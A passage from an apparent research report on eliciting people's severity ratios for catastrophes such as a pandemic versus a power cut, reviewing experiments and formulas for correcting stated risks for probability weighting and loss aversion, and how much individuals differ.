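Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns appear even without risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. A lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random, and its "mirror" paid the average of all 100 boxes. If 90 boxes held $25 and the rest were empty, the lottery gave a 90 per cent chance of $25. The mirror gave $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount was a mistake.

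People nevertheless overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many. Across the tasks, this pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one kind of task tended to show them in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 per cent of participants showed them in lotteries and not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing complicated objects and should not count when economists judge people's welfare.

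In a 2025 comment, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The median participant among those who made none valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of participants valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. Careless answers also look like probability weighting. A mirror with ten full boxes is worth $2.50, near the bottom of the scale, so someone who answers at random will usually overvalue it.

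Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, says that the questions were meant to train participants and that their error rate fell sharply as they went along. Even among participants with no errors, the average valuations of mirrors showed the patterns in every task, and the correlation with lotteries remained. This reply is only partly convincing, because careless answers distort averages more than medians, and people who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with lotteries too, which alone would produce a correlation.

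Wakker accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but disputes what they imply. Kahneman and Tversky derived their theory from general features of perception, such as people's greater sensitivity to changes than to levels, and never confined it to risk. If complexity causes probability weighting, it is an explanation of the weighting rather than an alternative to it. Wakker and Oprea both think that advisers should not treat weighting as a preference, so they disagree less about correction than their papers suggest.

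The experiments by Bernheim and colleagues are harder for both of them to explain. Bernheim and colleagues studied the common ratio effect, the shift towards riskier options when all the chances shrink, from which Prelec derived his formula. When 999 people chose between lotteries and between riskless versions of them, the effect appeared in both. When people first filled in a table of what each option would pay, the effect largely disappeared from the riskless tasks but persisted in the lotteries. Much of the similarity between the two sets of choices seems to have come from people who mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones.

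People who understood the lotteries better made choices that were no closer to expected utility. Those who filled in the table correctly showed a common ratio effect of 15 percentage points, compared with 8 points for those who made errors. This counts against misunderstanding as the whole explanation, but it does not prove that the effect is a considered preference. Checking the table misses some mistakes, including about a quarter of those people made in the riskless tasks.

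People's confidence in their choices is no better a guide to whether probability weighting is an error. The effect was stronger in choices that people felt sure about and reversed in those they felt unsure about. When asked why they had doubts about a risky choice, people most often said they could not know what they would get. Bernheim and colleagues infer that low confidence often reflects the riskiness of the option rather than a suspicion of having chosen badly. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and asked a further question. Of those whose main reason was not knowing what they would get, 74 per cent said this made them unsure which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber now suggest that some departures from expected utility reflect imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual preferences. If so, a system that has the information could still improve on those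 choices.

None of this evidence covers probabilities as low as those of the catastrophes in question. The smallest probability in Oprea's lotteries was 10 per cent, and in the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues it was 2 per cent.

### Noise in reading the numbers

A related explanation is that the distortion arises earlier, when the brain represents the amounts and probabilities. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, assume that people's impressions of each number are slightly random, and that people have learned to make the best use of these unreliable impressions. Someone whose impression is of a very low probability therefore does well to guess somewhat higher. Such a person can be trying to maximise expected wealth and still appear to overweight small chances.

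To measure the randomness, Khaw and colleagues showed people the same lotteries several times in random order. A model with separate noise for amounts and probabilities fitted the answers much better than one with noise only in the calculated expected value. As losses grew, people would pay less relative to the expected loss to avoid them, especially at low probabilities. This seems to conflict with Etchart-Vincent's finding that people are more pessimistic about larger losses at small probabilities. If Khaw and colleagues are right, the distortion should be corrected, but no single curve w(p) will do so at every stake. They also limit the claim about maximising wealth to small gambles, so it does not show how people would treat a pandemic if they could read the numbers perfectly.

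Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, derive the shape of the curve from similar assumptions. In their model, a probability p produces a noisy internal signal, and the person combines the signal with an expectation about which probabilities are common. Away from 0 and 1, and with little noise, the average error in the perceived probability is approximately

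d/dp [1/J(p)] + [1/J(p)] · d/dp [ln π(p)],

where J(p) is the precision of the signal and π(p) is the expectation. If signals are most precise near 0 and 1, then 1/J(p) grows as p rises from 0, and the first term makes small chances look too large. The second term pulls estimates towards probabilities that the person expects to meet. Close to 0 and 1, a further effect pushes estimates inwards.

Tong and colleagues found the predicted pattern of precision in data from tasks where people judged proportions of coloured dots, priced lotteries or chose between lotteries. They then ran an experiment in which the proportions of dots clustered around two values. People's expectations shifted towards those values, while the pattern of precision stayed the same.

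If expectations shape the weights, a measured curve partly reflects the experiment rather than the person. Someone who has just answered 50 questions about chances between 1 and 99 per cent may interpret 1 in 10,000 differently from someone who has been answering questions about tiny risks. Correcting answers for probability weighting would then require weights measured among similar questions.

### Caution near an irreversible failure

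Behaviour that looks like a bias can be the best policy for someone whose losses could become permanent. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied an idealised agent that moves up and down a scale of wealth and can never recover if it reaches the bottom. The agent values every unit of wealth equally and handles probabilities correctly. In one example, it chooses between a certain gain of 1 unit and a gamble with a 65 per cent chance of gaining 24 and a 35 per cent chance of losing 30. The gamble gains more on average, but within 30 units of the bottom a single loss would be permanent, so the best policy there is to take the certain gain.

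Even far from the bottom, the optimal value function falls more for a loss than it rises for a gain. Chen gives the limiting ratio as

λ = (z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z), where β·[p·z + (1 − p)·z^(−r)] = 1.

Here p is the chance of winning, r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain (not Buchak's risk function), β is how much the agent values the next period relative to the present one, and z is a number between 0 and 1. When β is 0.95, λ is about 2.2 in the example, close to Tversky and Kahneman's median of 2.25. When both options lose wealth on average, the same agent gambles when its wealth is near the bottom, as people often do with losses.

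Chen does not claim that this explains human behaviour, and the model does not include probability weighting. The result is therefore a reason to hesitate before removing loss aversion, but not a reason to keep probability weighting. If a catastrophe is irreversible, its utility should include the lost future. A respondent who considers that future should report a higher severity ratio without distorting any probability.

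### Asking respondents to reconsider

Several causes may operate at once, so an interviewer needs to determine which one dominates in a particular respondent. The table lists what each cause would imply.

| Main cause | What to do about the weighting | What to look for in one respondent |
|---|---|---|
| A considered attitude to risk | Keep it, using the respondent's own curve | They see the inconsistency, stand by both answers and do so again on another day |
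| Difficulty in valuing the options | Remove it | The same pattern appears in riskless tasks that they demonstrably understand |
| Noisy impressions of numbers | Remove it, with weights measured at similar stakes | Their answers to one repeated question vary widely |
| Expectations from recent questions | Remove it, with weights measured among similar questions | Their answer moves when the preceding questions use different probabilities |
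| Misunderstanding the question | Discard the answer and ask again | They fail a check on what each option involves |
| No settled preference | Report a range of ratios | Their answer changes with each new presentation |

The most direct way to separate an error from a considered attitude is to show the respondent the inconsistency. Suppose they find a certain power cut as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic. The interviewer then asks what chance of the pandemic is as bad as an even chance of the power cut. Independence requires 1 in 20,000. Someone whose weights follow Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses will say about 1 in 31,000, and someone whose weights follow Prelec's will say about 1 in 160,000.

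To explain the conflict, the interviewer can describe the second question as a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the respondent faces the original choice between two options they called equally bad; otherwise, nothing happens. The respondent may then revise either answer or keep both. Someone who revises is treating the discrepancy as a mistake, while someone who keeps both answers and explains why certainty matters to them has a view that Buchak would accept as rational.

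Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck used a similar procedure in a 2022 experiment. People said which axioms they wanted their choices to follow, chose between lotteries, and could then reconsider any choices that broke those axioms. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms.

Interviewers need to guard against respondents who change their answers only to please them. They can give arguments for both sides. They can also ask people whose answers were consistent to reconsider, to see how often people change their answers without a reason. Small discrepancies mean little, because someone who is nearly indifferent between two options may waver. The gap between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 31,000 could easily be noise, but an answer of 1 in 160,000 is harder to dismiss.

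Reconsideration can also leave an error in place. Someone who doubles every tiny chance but reads a coin toss correctly will answer 1 in 20,000 and pass the test, although their severity ratio is 5,000, not 10,000. Becoming consistent does not necessarily reveal the "true" ratio either, because the result depends on which answer the respondent changes. A respondent with Prelec's weights could reach a ratio of 10,000 by moving the second answer to 1 in 20,000, or 80,000 by moving the first to 1 in 80,000. Both are far above the 69 that the correction formula gives.

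The interviewer should therefore also show respondents what the corrected ratio would permit. At a ratio of 69, a system that maximises expected utility would accept a 1 in 70 chance of killing everyone to prevent a certain ten-day power cut. Most respondents would surely object. A defender of correction can reply that the same overweighting makes 1 in 70 sound worse than it is. But if people still object after thinking it through, a designer who applies the correction is overruling them because of a curve that nobody has tested at 1 in 10,000.

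## Correcting one person's answers

A designer who decides to remove probability weighting and loss aversion needs a formula that turns a stated risk into a corrected severity ratio. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed such formulas for standard gambles and certainty equivalents in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They intended the formulas as a fallback for when an interviewer cannot resolve inconsistencies with the respondent.

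### The formula for a standard gamble

Suppose the respondent thinks of the ten-day power cut as something that has already happened. Refusing the gamble then changes nothing. Accepting it brings a gain if life returns to normal and a loss if the pandemic comes. At the indifference risk p, the two balance:

w⁺(1 − p)·[u(S) − u(L)] = λ·w⁻(p)·[u(L) − u(C)],

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. Setting u(C) to 0 and u(S) to 1 gives the utility of the power cut:

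U = w⁺(1 − p) / (w⁺(1 − p) + λ·w⁻(p)).

Papers on health usually write p for the chance of the good outcome, so p and 1 − p change places in their version. The severity ratio is 1/(1 − U), which simplifies to

1 + w⁺(1 − p) / (λ·w⁻(p)).

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 medians give a 1 in 10,000 chance of loss a weight of 0.00173 and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of gain a weight of 0.994. The ratio is therefore 1 + 0.994/(2.25 × 0.00173), or about 256. The table gives the results for three indifference risks. The last column keeps λ at 2.25 but uses Prelec's curve with α at 0.65.

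| Indifference risk | Expected utility | Only loss aversion removed | Both removed, 1992 medians | Both removed, Prelec's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 45 | 11 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,400 | 256 | 32 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 444,000 | 6,100 | 111 |

For small risks, w⁺(1 − p) is close to 1, so the ratio is roughly 1/(λ·w⁻(p)). Loss aversion divides the uncorrected ratio by 2.25 whatever the risk. Probability weighting divides it by about 4 at 1 in 100, 17 at 1 in 10,000 and 72 at one in a million. An error in λ matters less than an error in the curve. At 1 in 10,000, lowering λ to 1.31, the average from the meta-analysis of financial lotteries, raises the ratio from 256 to about 440, whereas switching to Prelec's curve lowers it to 32.

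The correction also brings respondents' answers closer together. Someone who stops at 1 in a million appears to find the pandemic 10,000 times as bad as someone who stops at 1 in 100. Correcting with the 1992 medians reduces that factor to about 550, and correcting with Prelec's curve reduces it to 15.

### Certainty equivalents and the reference point

For a certainty equivalent, the correction depends on the respondent's reference point. If the reference point is the status quo, the pandemic is 1/w⁻(p) times as bad as the power cut they name. If it is the pandemic, every other outcome is a gain, and the ratio is 1/(1 − w⁺(1 − p)). When p is 1 in 10,000, the 1992 medians give a ratio of about 580 with the status quo as the reference point and about 170 with the pandemic.

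In the five-method study of health states, Bleichrodt and colleagues assumed that people judge gains and losses relative to an outcome in whichever option the interviewer leaves unchanged. In a standard gamble, that is the sure outcome. In a certainty-equivalent question, the sure outcome keeps changing, so people use one of the lottery's outcomes instead, and the 2001 data suggested that they used the worst one, death. It is hard to believe that anyone would use human extinction as a reference point and count a power cut as a gain. The status quo seems a more natural reference point for catastrophes, but using it means abandoning the assumption that fitted the 2001 data.

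Hershey and Schoemaker attributed the disagreement between the two kinds of question to a shift in the reference point. The formulas can be used to calculate how large the disagreement is. Suppose a respondent has the 1992 median parameters and finds the pandemic 577 times as bad as a ten-day power cut. When given a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic, they name ten days as the length of an equally bad power cut. But in a standard gamble with a ten-day power cut, they stop at a chance of about 1 in 32,500. Applying the right formula to each answer gives the same ratio of 577.

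An interviewer can look for the reference point by listening to how respondents reason. In *The Construction of Standard Gamble Utilities*, Van Osch and Stiggelbout (2005) had 45 healthy people think aloud while they valued arthritis states, to find out which outcome they measured gains and losses from. A respondent who says "at least the lights would come back on" is probably measuring from the power cut, while one who says "I'd be giving up ten days for nothing" is probably measuring from ordinary life.

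### The 2001 experiment

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested their formulas on people who answered both certainty-equivalent questions and standard gambles. They excluded two participants who refused to make any trade-offs and one other, which left 48. Half of them answered the certainty-equivalent questions first, and the other half started with the standard gambles. Correcting the answers with the 1992 medians removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

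The raw data that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) put online show how much the correction changed the utilities. The file identifies the questions only by symbols, but the omitted participant's answers match those of someone who maximised expected years of life in lotteries between 0 and 40 more years. If that reading is right, the standard gambles asked about 5, 10, 15, 25 and 35 years for certain. The table shows utilities calculated from the median answers, with 0 for death and 1 for 40 years. The certainty-equivalent figures are interpolated, and the correction applied to them takes death as the reference point.

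| Years for certain | Standard gamble, uncorrected | Certainty equivalent, uncorrected | Standard gamble, corrected | Certainty equivalent, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

This is an impressive result for parameters that came from 25 American students choosing between sums of money, but it holds for the median and not for every participant. Participant 23's standard gamble gave 10 years a utility of 0.15, while their certainty equivalents gave it 0.35. Correction changes these figures to 0.12 and 0.34, which does not narrow the gap.

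### Later tests in health

The correction did less well on a different problem in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble* (Oliver, 2003). Thirty students and graduates in London said what chance of successful treatment they would need before giving up a guaranteed number of years of life for the possibility of more. In some questions failure meant immediate death, and in others it meant living for 10 or 20 years. Oliver could therefore calculate the utility of 20 years, for example, from one gamble or by combining the answers to several, and the results should agree.

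Three of Oliver's seven comparisons showed a significant discrepancy under expected utility. Correcting for both probability weighting and loss aversion with the 1992 medians also left three, though not all the same ones. Correcting for weighting alone left five, and correcting for loss aversion alone left one. Oliver tentatively concluded that it may be appropriate to correct for loss aversion and leave the probabilities as they are.

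For a catastrophe, that advice would change the ratio at 1 in 10,000 from 256 to 4,400. But Oliver's questions provide little evidence about risks that small. In the gambles between death and 40 years, the median respondent accepted risks of death from 2 to 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the 1992 curve gives a weight of 0.29, which is close to the probability. With 30 people, finding no significant discrepancy is also weak evidence of consistency.

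van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, compared standard gambles with time trade-offs, which ask how many years in good health are as good as the rest of one's life in poor health. Time trade-offs involve no probabilities, so probability weighting cannot affect them. Forty-five healthy people valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis by both methods, and the analysis used 43 of them. The uncorrected standard gambles gave higher utilities than the time trade-offs. The correction that takes the sure outcome as the reference point reduced them too far, to well below the time trade-offs. A correction that treats every outcome as a gain from death matched the time trade-offs best.

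van Osch and colleagues nevertheless prefer the correction that overshot. They told respondents to imagine the sure health state as their current one, which makes it the obvious reference point. They also argue that time trade-offs are themselves too high, because people dislike giving up years of life and pay too much attention to them. If so, a correct result should fall below the time trade-offs. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the correction difficult to test, since agreement and disagreement with time trade-offs can both count in its favour.

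A meta-analysis, *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2008), gives some reason to doubt that time trade-offs are too high. It pooled 27 studies in which the same people valued health states in more than one way, including on a rating scale. People's ratings depend on which other states they are rating, but that error should average out over many studies. Time trade-offs and ratings differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which suggests that the biases in time trade-offs largely cancel. Among the 1,318 people who gave both ratings and standard gambles, ratings were 0.23 standard deviations lower, and the full correction reduced that difference to 0.01.

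This result supports the formula less strongly than it appears to, because Doctor and colleagues applied the formula to each study's average instead of to individual answers. The correction is steepest close to certainty, so the two procedures give different results. If half of a group require an 80 per cent chance of success and the other half require certainty, the average is 90 per cent, which the formula turns into 0.65. Correcting each person's answer and then averaging gives 0.76. Had Doctor and colleagues corrected individual answers, the standard gambles would probably have stayed somewhat above the ratings, which would make the correction too weak. In the five-method study it was too strong for some comparisons, where certainty equivalents were below standard gambles before the correction and above them afterwards. The evidence from health therefore does not establish whether the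 correction is too strong or too weak.

### Avoiding the weights altogether

The trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, introduced in 1996, is the one Hajimoladarvish used to find evenly spaced losses without knowing the weights. Suppose one option is a one-in-three chance of a ten-day power cut and otherwise a three-day cut. The other is a one-in-three chance of a longer cut, x₁, and otherwise a one-day cut. The interviewer varies x₁ until the respondent is indifferent, then puts x₁ in place of the ten-day cut and looks for the next length, x₂. Writing w for the weight of the one-in-three chance, the two answers mean

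w·D(x₁) + (1 − w)·D(1 day) = w·D(10 days) + (1 − w)·D(3 days)

w·D(x₂) + (1 − w)·D(1 day) = w·D(x₁) + (1 − w)·D(3 days).

Subtracting one line from the other leaves D(x₂) − D(x₁) = D(x₁) − D(10 days), so the two steps are equally bad whatever the value of w. Loss aversion cancels out too, because every outcome is a loss. The respondent doesn't need to know the probability, as long as they treat it the same way each time.

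The weights cancel only if the outcomes stay in the same order from better to worse, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Here, every cut in the sequence must last longer than three days. To turn equal steps into a severity ratio, the interviewer also needs a sequence that starts from the status quo. For that sequence, the two fixed outcomes must be worse than anything in it. Covering the whole range therefore takes at least two overlapping sequences.

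Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 people with questions about how long they would live after an operation. The 41 people with usable answers gave sequences that averaged 6, 11, 17, 23 and 31.5 years. By construction, 23 years is three quarters of the way up this scale. Twenty people also answered standard gambles, which put it at 0.875 on average. Falling from 31.5 years to 6 is therefore eight times as bad as falling from 31.5 to 23 according to the standard gambles, but four times as bad according to the trade-off method. Correcting the standard gambles with the 1992 medians lowers the ratio from eight to 2.6, which is again too far, though part of the overshoot may come from correcting an average.

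The participants in the 2001 experiment also answered trade-off questions, and their answers provide a check on both corrected methods. The median sequence starts at 0 and reaches 8 years after three steps and 23 after six, so 8 years has half the utility of 23. Correction moved the standard gambles' estimate of that halfway point from about 6 years to 8.0, and the certainty equivalents' estimate from about 10 to 8.5.

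In the same data, the correction seems to fail at very low risks. The median participant would accept a 2 per cent risk of death for a chance of 40 years instead of a certain 35. Under expected utility, this means that losing all 40 years is 50 times as bad as losing the last five. The correction lowers the ratio to 7, which is roughly right, since continuing the trade-off sequence at the pace of its last step gives about 11. Participants 9 and 25, however, would accept a risk of only 1 in 10,000. The correction lowers their ratio from 10,000 to 256, but their trade-off sequences imply a ratio of about 9. The corrected ratio would be right only if they valued the years from 35 to 40 about a thirtieth as much as the same number of years on the last step of their sequences.

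That is possible, because neither sequence went beyond 30 years. Choosing the two most extreme answers out of 48 also makes them more likely to be mistakes, and someone who writes 0.9999 may just mean "almost certain". But a respondent who tells an interviewer that the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 may just mean that it is almost certain not to happen, and no standard weighting curve would correct for that.

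### Why extinction is hard to fit in

The trade-off method needs outcomes that an interviewer can make gradually better or worse. An interviewer can do this with the length of a power cut but not with extinction. Even when the outcomes were years of life, Wakker and Deneffe had to drop four people because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. An interviewer could use death tolls instead and build a sequence from a thousand deaths to several billion. But the respondent may think the last step, to extinction, is much worse than the extra deaths alone would make it.

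An interviewer can get round this by keeping extinction fixed and varying the milder outcome in the other option. The respondent compares a chance of extinction, and otherwise a minor loss r, with the same chance of the worst disaster in the sequence, and otherwise a loss R′. They adjust R′ until the two are equally bad. If the earlier steps used r and R as their fixed outcomes, extinction lies

[D(R′) − D(r)] / [D(R) − D(r)]

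ordinary steps beyond the worst disaster. The weights cancel again, provided that the interviewer has already measured these three losses on the same scale.

This method has a limited range because R′ must not be worse than the worst disaster. With a 10 per cent chance, which has a weight of 0.17 on the 1992 curve, extinction can be at most 5.9 times as bad as that disaster. A smaller chance extends the range but brings back the tiny probabilities the method was meant to avoid. Covering a severity ratio of 10,000 at 10 per cent would take a chain of about six links. The interviewer would then be chaining again, as in the British road safety study, but would not have to correct each link for weighting.

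Errors accumulate within a single sequence too. If they are independent and of similar size, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth value to be three times that in the first. Some people also avoid the judgement by adding the same amount each time, as 16 of the 81 in their analysed samples did. The resulting values are evenly spaced, but they may reflect this arithmetic more than the person's preferences.

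### Measuring one person's weights

If the interviewer has only a standard gamble between the power cut and the pandemic, they can instead measure the respondent's own weights and put them into the formula. One way starts with two power cuts, the longer of which trade-off questions have shown to be twice as bad as the shorter. The respondent says what chance q of the longer cut is as bad as having the shorter cut for certain. Then 2·w(q) = 1, so q has a weight of one half. Next, the respondent says what chance of the longer cut is as bad as a chance q of the shorter one, and that chance has a weight of one quarter. Each further question halves the weight again.

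van de Kuilen and Wakker (2011), in *Electronic Companion to The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes toward Risk*, give the details of an experiment that used this principle with gains. They needed two amounts of money to set up the scale, and then the probabilities with weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. They found each by bisection in five choices, so a full set takes 35 choices. They removed people who chose the same side in all five choices of a key question, because those people had evidently not paid attention.

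Reaching a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes longer. Its weight lies between 1/512 and 1/1,024 on the 1992 curve for losses, so the interviewer needs ten halvings. On Prelec's curve it lies between 1/64 and 1/128, which takes seven. Each halving takes five choices and setting up the two power cuts takes ten more, so the total is 45 to 60 choices. Measuring loss aversion takes about five more, to find how large a gain must be to balance a given loss on a coin toss. The weights for gains hardly matter otherwise, since w⁺(1 − p) is close to 1.

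Imprecise answers are a bigger obstacle than the number of answers needed. Van de Kuilen and Wakker simulated 1,000 respondents who made random errors. The standard deviation of the measured probability was 7 per cent of its average for a weight of 1/2, 13 per cent for 1/4 and 21 per cent for 1/8. This percentage would be much larger after seven or ten halvings.

Fitting a formula to a few moderate probabilities avoids most of these questions, but the answer can then depend on which formula is chosen. Van de Kuilen and Wakker fitted five formulas to the same people's weights. The median participant underweighted chances of gain across most of the range and showed no sign of overweighting small ones. Prelec's formula fitted badly but still produced the familiar inverse-S curve, with a median α of 0.59. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, that curve gives a weight of 0.024. A simple power function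 with its median parameter gives about one in a million, and a version of Prelec's formula with a second parameter gives about two in a billion. For the median participant, the 35 choices measured no probability below 28.5 per cent.

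## Whether population averages can replace individual measurement

Measuring one respondent's probability weights down to 1 in 10,000 takes 45 to 60 choices, and small errors grow because each question builds on the last. Published averages require no further questions, so a designer can apply them to people who won't do a second session. In the 2001 experiment with years of life, using medians from 25 other people removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and certainty equivalents, at least for the median participant.

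The population average can be a more accurate estimate of a person's α than an individual measurement. If most people's α lies within 0.1 of the average, but a short test is typically off by 0.3, the average is usually the better guess.

Li, Li and Wakker (2013), in *If nudge cannot be applied*, also argue that an analyst should not assume a client is unbiased just because the client's answers contain no contradiction. A single standard gamble produces only one answer, so no contradiction can appear. They compare this mistake to a doctor declaring a disease absent without testing for it. Since many studies have found biases in standard gambles, they think an analyst should expect the same biases in the next client.

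This is a good reason to use the population average to choose the direction of correction. Whether the average also gives the right amount of correction depends on how much people differ.

### How much people differ

The experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker allows a rough comparison between real differences between people and measurement error. They found the chance of winning to which each participant gave a weight of one half. These chances had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across participants, compared with 4 in a simulation of random errors. For a weight of one eighth, the standard deviation was 69 per cent of the mean among participants and 21 per cent in the simulation. Real people may make larger errors than the simulation assumed, but those errors would have to be several times larger to account for the whole spread.

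People's curves also differ in shape. In a study by Mohammed Abdellaoui (2000), as reported by Van de Kuilen and Wakker, 62.5 per cent of participants had an inverse-S curve and 30 per cent a convex one. Gonzalez and Wu (1999) is also often cited for the size of individual differences.

In *Risk and Rationality: Uncovering Heterogeneity in Probability Distortion* (2010), Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper looked for distinct types of people in two Swiss data sets and one Chinese one, all with real gains and losses. About 80 per cent of participants weighted probabilities non-linearly, to varying degrees. The other 20 per cent weighted them almost linearly and behaved much like people who maximise expected money. The model assigned nearly everyone to one type or the other with a probability close to 1. Van de Kuilen and Wakker are less impressed by this result because they are not sure the model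 would have given many people intermediate probabilities even if the choices had been random.

For the near-linear fifth, any correction for probability weighting introduces an error where there was none. An average over both types describes neither.

The widest survey is by l'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, who tested 2,939 students in 30 countries. Each student gave certainty equivalents for 27 lotteries over gains or losses and answered one question that mixed the two. At local prices, the largest gain was worth about €30 and the largest loss about €20. L'Haridon and Vieider fitted a version of Prelec's formula with a second parameter, β, which raises or lowers the whole curve:

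w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

For all the students together, α was 0.60 for gains and 0.64 for losses, and λ was 1.94, all close to the figures in common use. Every country showed some insensitivity to probability, but the amount varied. For losses, most countries had an α between 0.5 and 0.9, with Guatemala's curve almost straight and those of Cambodia and Nigeria extremely flat in the middle. Students in poorer countries were less sensitive to probability and more averse to losses, though they were also more willing to take risks overall.

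These differences matter a great deal at a risk of 1 in 10,000. L'Haridon and Vieider's regression on national income gives male students an α for losses of 0.88 in a country as rich as the United States, and 0.66 in a country with the same level of inequality but a tenth of the income per person. If the formula held for tiny probabilities, an indifference risk of 1 in 10,000 would correspond to a severity ratio of about 600 in the richer country and about 70 in the poorer one. A designer who used one country's average in the other would get the severity ratio wrong by a factor of more than eight.

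Using a separate average for each country would solve only part of the problem. A student's country explained a little over 30 per cent of the variance in α, 13 per cent of the variance in β for gains and 6 per cent for losses. Adding individual characteristics explained little more. Women, students with lower marks and students of the social sciences were somewhat less sensitive to probability on average, but the differences within each group were far larger. Questions about a person's background are therefore unlikely to replace questions about risk.

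L'Haridon and Vieider also estimated how α varies from person to person. For losses, 76 per cent of students had an α below 1, and 14 per cent had one between 0.9 and 1.1. If the logarithm of α is roughly normally distributed, as the model assumes, these shares imply that the middle 80 per cent of people have an α between about 0.4 and 1.3. With β at 1, an indifference risk of 1 in 10,000 would then mean a ratio of 12 for someone at the bottom of that range and more than 40 million for someone at the top. The 40 million should not be taken literally, because the smallest probability in the experiment was one in eight and both ratios are extrapolated from the formula.

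### Two respondents with the same answer

Suppose respondents A and B both stop at a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic when the alternative is a certain ten-day power cut. Both take the status quo as the reference point, so loss aversion plays no part. Their weights follow Prelec's original formula, with an α of 1 for A and 0.3 for B. The severity ratio is 1/w(p), or

exp((−ln p)^α) = exp(9.21^α).

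Respondent A weights probabilities at their stated values and considers the pandemic 10,000 times as bad as the power cut. Respondent B considers it only about 7 times as bad but gives a 1 in 10,000 chance a weight of about one seventh. An interviewer who knows only that the average probability-weighting parameter α is 0.65 will correct both answers in the same way.

| | A | B | Mean of the two |
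|---|---|---|---|
| True severity ratio | 10,000 | 7 | about 5,000 |
| Ratio after average correction | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The corrected figure is 145 times too low for A and ten times too high for B. These errors don't cancel out across the group, because the formula is not linear in α. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.65 multiplies the ratio by ten, and the same increase again multiplies it by 145. When everyone gives the same answer, the ratio at the average α is therefore always below the average of the true ratios.

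Other kinds of average don't give 69 either. The geometric mean of the true ratios, which limits the influence of very large values, is 265. Averaging the two people's weights and taking the reciprocal gives 14.

An average correction can work better for estimating the median severity ratio. If everyone names the same indifference risk, the person with the median α also has the median severity ratio, so correcting with the median α gives the right ratio for that person. This fits the results of the 2001 experiment. But an AI system acting for one user needs that user's ratio, which usually differs from the median.

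The correction can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose three people all find the pandemic 69 times as bad as the power cut, but have α values of 0.5, 0.65 and 1. They will stop at risks of 1 in 61 million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 69. Correcting all three with the population average of 0.65 gives ratios of about 680, 69 and 13. A reader would conclude that they held very different views of the pandemic, when they differ only in how they respond to small chances.

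The average correction produces smaller errors at larger probabilities. If A and B had both stopped at 1 in 10, their true ratios would be 10 and 3.6, and the average correction would give 5.6, which is within a factor of two of each and not far below their mean of 6.8. The health studies mostly used chances of this size, so their success with average parameters is weak evidence about how well they would work at 1 in 10,000. Chaining keeps the questions in this range, but the errors multiply. Over four links, the average correction gives 970, compared with true ratios of 10,000 for A and 170 for B, though this is still a clear improvement on a direct question.

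### What an average correction would need

An average correction would be valid for individuals only if people's probability weights varied little, researchers knew the shape of the weighting curve at tiny probabilities, weights measured with modest sums of money also applied to catastrophes, and the weighting was an error.

An average correction is acceptable only if α varies little between people, and how little depends on the indifference risk. At 1 in 10,000, a correction that assumes an α of 0.65 is within a factor of two only for people whose own α is between 0.57 and 0.72. L'Haridon and Vieider's figures for losses imply that about one person in five is in that range. The average correction would be acceptable if α varied only between 0.60 and 0.70, since the ratios would run from 44 to 113, but no large study has found so little variation.

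Nobody knows the curve's shape in the tail well enough either, and averaging over more people does not help. A designer could know the mean α for all humans, measured at probabilities above 10 per cent, and still not know how much weight people give to a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The evidence on stakes is more encouraging for losses than for gains. In *Rationality on the rise*, Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) gave 153 students in Beijing 56 lotteries with real money. Half used sums of 4 to 55 yuan, and half used sums about 17 times as large. The top prize of 950 yuan was more than the average student had to spend in a month. When gains were larger, participants gave less weight to the chance of winning, especially when that chance was small. For losses, the weights showed no consistent change.

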